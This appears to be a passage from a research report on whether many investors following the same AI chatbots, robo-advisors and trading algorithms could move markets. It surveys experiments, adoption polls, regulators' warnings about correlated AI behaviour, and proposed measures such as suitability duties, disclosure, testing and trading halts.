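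The clearest evidence that shared advice can move a real market predates chatbots. *Destabilizing Financial Advice* (Da, Larrain and colleagues, 2018) studied a Chilean advisory firm that told its followers when to switch their pension savings between share funds and bond funds. Its recommendations mostly followed recent returns, like those of the trend-following advisor in the forecasting market. So many people switched at once that they moved share and bond prices, and pension funds held more cash to cover withdrawals.

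Robo-advisors could have the opposite effect, because most of them return portfolios to fixed proportions. If a client has $60 in shares and $40 in bonds and shares rise by 10 per cent, the program sells $2.40 of shares to restore the 60-40 split. Millions of clients would then sell together after a rise and buy together after a fall. Target-date funds, a type of retirement fund, rebalance in the same way. Parker, Schoar and Sun (2023), in *Retail Financial Innovation and Stock Market Dynamics*, found that shares heavily held by these funds had lower returns after the stock market had done well. Many clients trading together can therefore steady or unsettle the market, depending on the rule they follow.

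### Where the laboratory and the field disagree

In both field and laboratory studies, algorithms that post offers make trading easier, but the findings on volatility differ. Both algorithms in Corgnet and colleagues' market reduced volatility, whereas Boehmer, Fong and Wu found that it rose in the short term. A market with a single algorithm does not include the interaction between programs that accelerated the flash crash. When Asparouhova and colleagues let several people launch robots, sudden price jumps became more common, as on real exchanges.

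The studies also disagree about whether programs that accept other traders' offers correct prices. In their field study, Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan conclude that they do, but the liquidity-taking bots in Angerer and colleagues' twin-asset laboratory markets did not reliably reduce mispricing. Brogaard and colleagues count a price change as correct if it lasts, so a rise that begins a two-year bubble would count as correct. Angerer and colleagues compare the price with the known value. Both findings could therefore be right if algorithms correct errors that last seconds but leave bubbles untouched.

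Institutional investors' trading costs fell in the 42 stock markets, while people in Corgnet and colleagues' experiment lost money to an algorithm that accepted their outdated offers. Large institutions use algorithms to split up and time their own orders, so they are less exposed to this kind of loss than a person who types an offer and leaves it standing.

The experiments and the real-market studies of chatbots measure different behaviour. The herding experiments gave each trader a separate signal, whereas Xiaoxue He and the before-and-after studies looked for investors who traded alike because they had consulted the same source.

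## Adoption of AI advice and the rules proposed for it

Investors who consult the same chatbot can move prices only if enough of them act on its answers. Surveys are much better at measuring how many investors use chatbots than how many act on the answers.

Opinium's *AI and Investing*, a June 2026 poll of 836 UK investors, found that 54 per cent had used AI for information related to investing. The share was 78 per cent among investors aged 18 to 34 and 22 per cent among those aged 55 or over. Results from other surveys vary widely. The fund manager Fidelity International found that one in four UK retail investors turn to AI to support financial decisions (Professional Paraplanner, *One in four retail investors turn to AI to support financial decisions*), while the US financial company SoFi put the share of investors who use AI for decisions at 75 per cent (WSB-TV, *AI investing survey 2026*,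 2026). An earlier study, *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024), found that nearly half of 2,175 retail investors used generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret information.

Far fewer people say they let AI choose for them. The table also lists two surveys, Finimize's *40% of retail investors use AI for research weekly* (2026) and EY's *Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026).

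| Survey | People asked | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinium | 836 UK investors | Had used AI for information related to investing | 54% |
| Finimize | 2,808 retail investors worldwide | Used AI for research every week | 40% |
| Opinium | 836 UK investors | Used AI to check their own decisions | 12% |
| Opinium | 836 UK investors | Used AI for ideas on what to invest in | 11% |
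| EY | 18,152 adults in 23 countries | Had let AI choose a financial provider | 14% |
| EY | 18,152 adults in 23 countries | Had let AI manage their finances with little or no human intervention | 11% |

The last figure may include people who use a budgeting app, so it probably overstates how many let AI invest for them. Answers about willingness are even less reliable. Jones (2026), in *Half of investors have used AI for investment advice, finds poll*, reports that about six in ten people in the Opinium poll would be comfortable letting AI choose where to invest, yet only 45 per cent of the investors said they trusted chatbots for investment guidance.

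The research company STRAT7 (2026) asked 1,000 UK adults how much they had invested because of AI advice. The average was £2,354, but people may misremember such sums, and a few large ones can greatly raise an average. The best evidence on whether investors act on AI advice is still Baldinger's trading data, in which investors did not act on most of the chatbot's buy recommendations.

### How concentrated the advice is

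There seems to be no public figure for each chatbot's share of investors' questions, and the closest data cover financial firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) describes a survey of 196 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The three largest providers accounted for 79 per cent of the firms' cloud and computing relationships. In the survey's 2024 edition, the top three made up 73 per cent of the cloud providers that firms named and 44 per cent of the model providers (Lewis Silkin, 2024).

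Only the model figure helps show whether investors get the same advice. Brokers that run the same model may give all their clients the same answer, even if they use different cloud providers. Sharing a cloud provider matters mainly if that provider fails, since its customers can run different models. The 44 per cent is also two years old and counts business relationships, so a model that serves ten million customers may count no more than one that sorts an insurer's post.

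Figures for robo-advisors are also doubtful. The Japan Times (2025) reported a forecast that the industry's revenue would grow from $61.75 billion in 2024 to $470.91 billion in 2029. Robo-advisors commonly charge about 0.25 per cent a year. At that fee, revenue of $61.75 billion would require $24.7 trillion under management, which is implausible for robo-advisors alone. The forecast also includes banks and wealth managers that offer automated advice.

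Professional firms still rarely let AI trade. In the UK survey, 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), but only 2 per cent had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9 per cent expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide what to trade, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). For now, AI is therefore more likely to affect prices through the people who take its advice than through agents that trade by themselves.

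### Why regulators expect investors to move together

The Financial Stability Board raised concerns in its 2024 report about market participants using similar tools, which Hansen and Lee summarise as a risk that participants will all model the world in the same way. In its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund expected AI to improve risk management and make markets more liquid, but warned that prices could swing more sharply under stress if AI models all respond to a shock in the same way.

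The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, wrote in its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* that AI could make markets more efficient, but might also lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike in a crisis, amplifying the shock.

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue in *AI Financial Crises* (2024) that AI could speed up runs. An institution hit by a shock can hold its assets or sell them, and if others are going to sell, the first to sell loses least. Suppose the first sellers receive 97 for an asset and the last receive 80. A fund that spends two days gathering information may lose 17 by waiting, while an AI system that decides in a minute has no such delay. If many systems decide to sell, a run that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours, leaving central banks little time to lend.

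The Financial Policy Committee used much the same reasoning in November 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), it said that autonomous systems could speed up the movement of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to react, even if every system did what its owner intended. It also judged that agents had so far seen limited use in systemically important functions. The Bank's latest *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that common technologies and providers are deepening the connections between institutions.

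The Bank's view of regulation has also shifted. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's accusation that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, pointing to its simulations of herding among AI agents. In June its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said of the existing rules in *Agents of change* (2026): "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents." The Bank had for years called those rules sufficient, and Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, read the speech as a sign that it now wanted rules specific to agentic AI.

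### The case that AI advice calms markets

Hansen and Lee disagree with the regulators about herding. They argue that AI advice could make reactions to news more varied and reduce correlation, because the models in their experiment traded on their own information and ignored the crowd. When told to play an ordinary human, the models followed their private signal in 90 per cent of decisions, compared with 67 per cent as a professional trader and 54 per cent as a robo-advisor. They never herded in any role. However, these tests used the version of the market in which herding is never profitable, so they show only that the models avoided one obvious mistake.

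Hansen and Lee add that herding can be useful. When depositors rush to withdraw from an insolvent bank, each acts sensibly and the bank faces the consequences of its losses.

A stronger argument for AI advice is that correlation does no harm if the advice is to do nothing. If a chatbot told a million people to keep their index funds during a crash, and they all did, their behaviour would be perfectly correlated and the market would be steadier. Baldinger's assistant leaned towards index funds, and some robo-advisors made their users chase trends less. But these data come from ordinary months, and the regulators are worried about a crisis. Testing their concern would require asking the popular chatbots the same questions while prices are falling sharply and comparing the answers.

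The answers might not be calm. A professor quoted by CUHK Business School, who studied investors' questions on a Chinese AI platform, says that generative AI "aggregates and echoes existing market sentiment". A chatbot that does this would give optimistic answers in a boom and might give pessimistic ones in a crash. The professor also warns that if users trust the answers and act on them together, they could push up a share's price.

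### Current rules

The UK's FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, although a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit, according to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. Someone who loses money on a chatbot's tip has no claim to the compensation that covers regulated advice. In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments. Of these, 44 per cent wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated, and 32 per cent expected compensation if it went wrong.

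The gap may not last. According to the Chinese news site 金融界, in *英央行发布半年度评估！AI暗藏金融稳定多重风险，FCA称监管陷军备竞赛* (2026), an FCA report of 7 July 2026 called for a review of whether the rules cover the use of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The report also recommended that the FCA assess the risks of unregulated models in personal finance within three to six months.

The FCA has made it easier for regulated firms to compete with chatbots. From April 2026, banks can give customers more help with pensions and investments, according to Introducer Today's *Over half of investors use AI platforms for guidance* (2025). Under this scheme, called targeted support, firms make suggestions designed for groups of customers in similar circumstances. This is cheaper than individual advice and may be much better than none, but it means that many people receive the same recommendation.

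Under the EU law MiFID II, a firm needs authorisation to give personal investment recommendations and must check that each one suits the client's knowledge, finances, goals and tolerance for risk. The firm remains responsible for this check when software carries it out, so the law covers robo-advisors. The EU's AI Act imposes strict duties on the uses it lists as high-risk, which include credit scoring but not investment advice.

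US robo-advisors come under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 and must act in the client's best interest. The Act covers people and companies that advise others about securities for pay, but exempts publishers whose advice is general and impersonal. A chatbot that anyone can use but that tailors each answer to the user does not clearly belong to either group. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the Act, proposed requiring firms to remove conflicts of interest from software that steers investors. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

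All these duties concern whether advice suits the individual client. None limits how many clients may receive the same recommendation on the same day, so a firm could meet every duty while its advice moved the market.

### Measures and what each would change

A model makes a recommendation, investors decide whether to follow it, and their orders move the price. Each proposed measure acts on one of these steps.

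Extending the duty of suitability to chatbots would regulate the recommendation itself. A model required to weigh a client's age, income and savings as well as stated risk tolerance would give different portfolios to people who now receive the same one, so their orders would overlap less. The duty would have little effect when investors ask whether a particular share is cheap, because the answer does not depend on the client. Researchers have tested how well models tailor advice, but apparently not whether tailoring changes prices.

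Disclosure is meant to influence the investor's decision, but the warning about a bank's bonus in the index-fund experiment did not make investors more sceptical. A notice that many others have received the same advice might work better, since sellers in Rebholz and colleagues' pricing experiment reacted less to advice they knew was shared. Nobody seems to have tested such a notice on investors.

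Regulators can also require tests before a system reaches the public. MiFID II already requires firms that trade by algorithm to test their programs, notify the regulator and be able to cancel all their orders at once. The FCA lets firms try out AI under its AI Live Testing scheme, and its *AI in financial services* (2026) draws examples of good and poor practice from the scheme. The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices for responsible AI adoption cover testing and incident management.

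Firms may struggle to carry out these tests on models they buy. In the UK survey, only 24 per cent said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, according to 凤凰网. A platform can also change a chatbot's behaviour overnight by rewriting its instructions, as Baldinger's did. A model that passes when tested alone may also fail among other traders, like the two that forecast the right price among their own copies but joined bubbles started by others. Project Logos, run by the Bank of England with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, is designed to address this problem by putting AI portfolio managers into a simulated market to learn which features of their design cause herding. Breeden said this work could also examine whether agents' goals could include the public interest. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, prompts that discouraged trend-following lowered prices,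 though only in markets without people.

Trading halts act on orders. Breeden raised the possibility of a switch that stops trading across a market if faulty AI models cause a collapse. The five-second pause in 2010 preceded the recovery from the flash crash, but one case cannot show that the pause caused the recovery. In a 2001 study of a laboratory market without AI, Lucy Ackert, Bryan Church and Narayanan Jayaraman found that halts did not bring prices closer to fundamental value and that people rushed to trade before trading stopped. A halt gives investors time to think, but they might spend that time asking the same chatbot what is going on.

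Speed bumps delay orders to curb the race between fast programs. A delay for everyone doesn't change who arrives first, but if only the traders who accept offers have to wait, a market maker gains time to withdraw an outdated price before a faster program takes it. In Khapko and Zoican's experiment, delays that spared the market maker reduced participants' spending on speed by about 20 per cent, while equal delays did not reduce it. Neither kind of delay would address the problem of many investors following the same AI advice, because people who read a chatbot's answer and buy hours later will not notice the delay. Batch auctions, which reduced spending on speed in a similar experiment, have the same limitation.

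The last measure is to have more AI providers. The Bank of England told Parliament in an April 2026 letter that it and the FCA had set up a consortium working on concentration among model providers. More providers would limit the damage from one faulty update. They would not necessarily make advice more varied, because models from different companies can make much the same errors, and mixing models did not reliably prevent bubbles in *Machine Spirits*. A regulator that wants varied advice would therefore have to compare the models' answers rather than rely on the number of providers.
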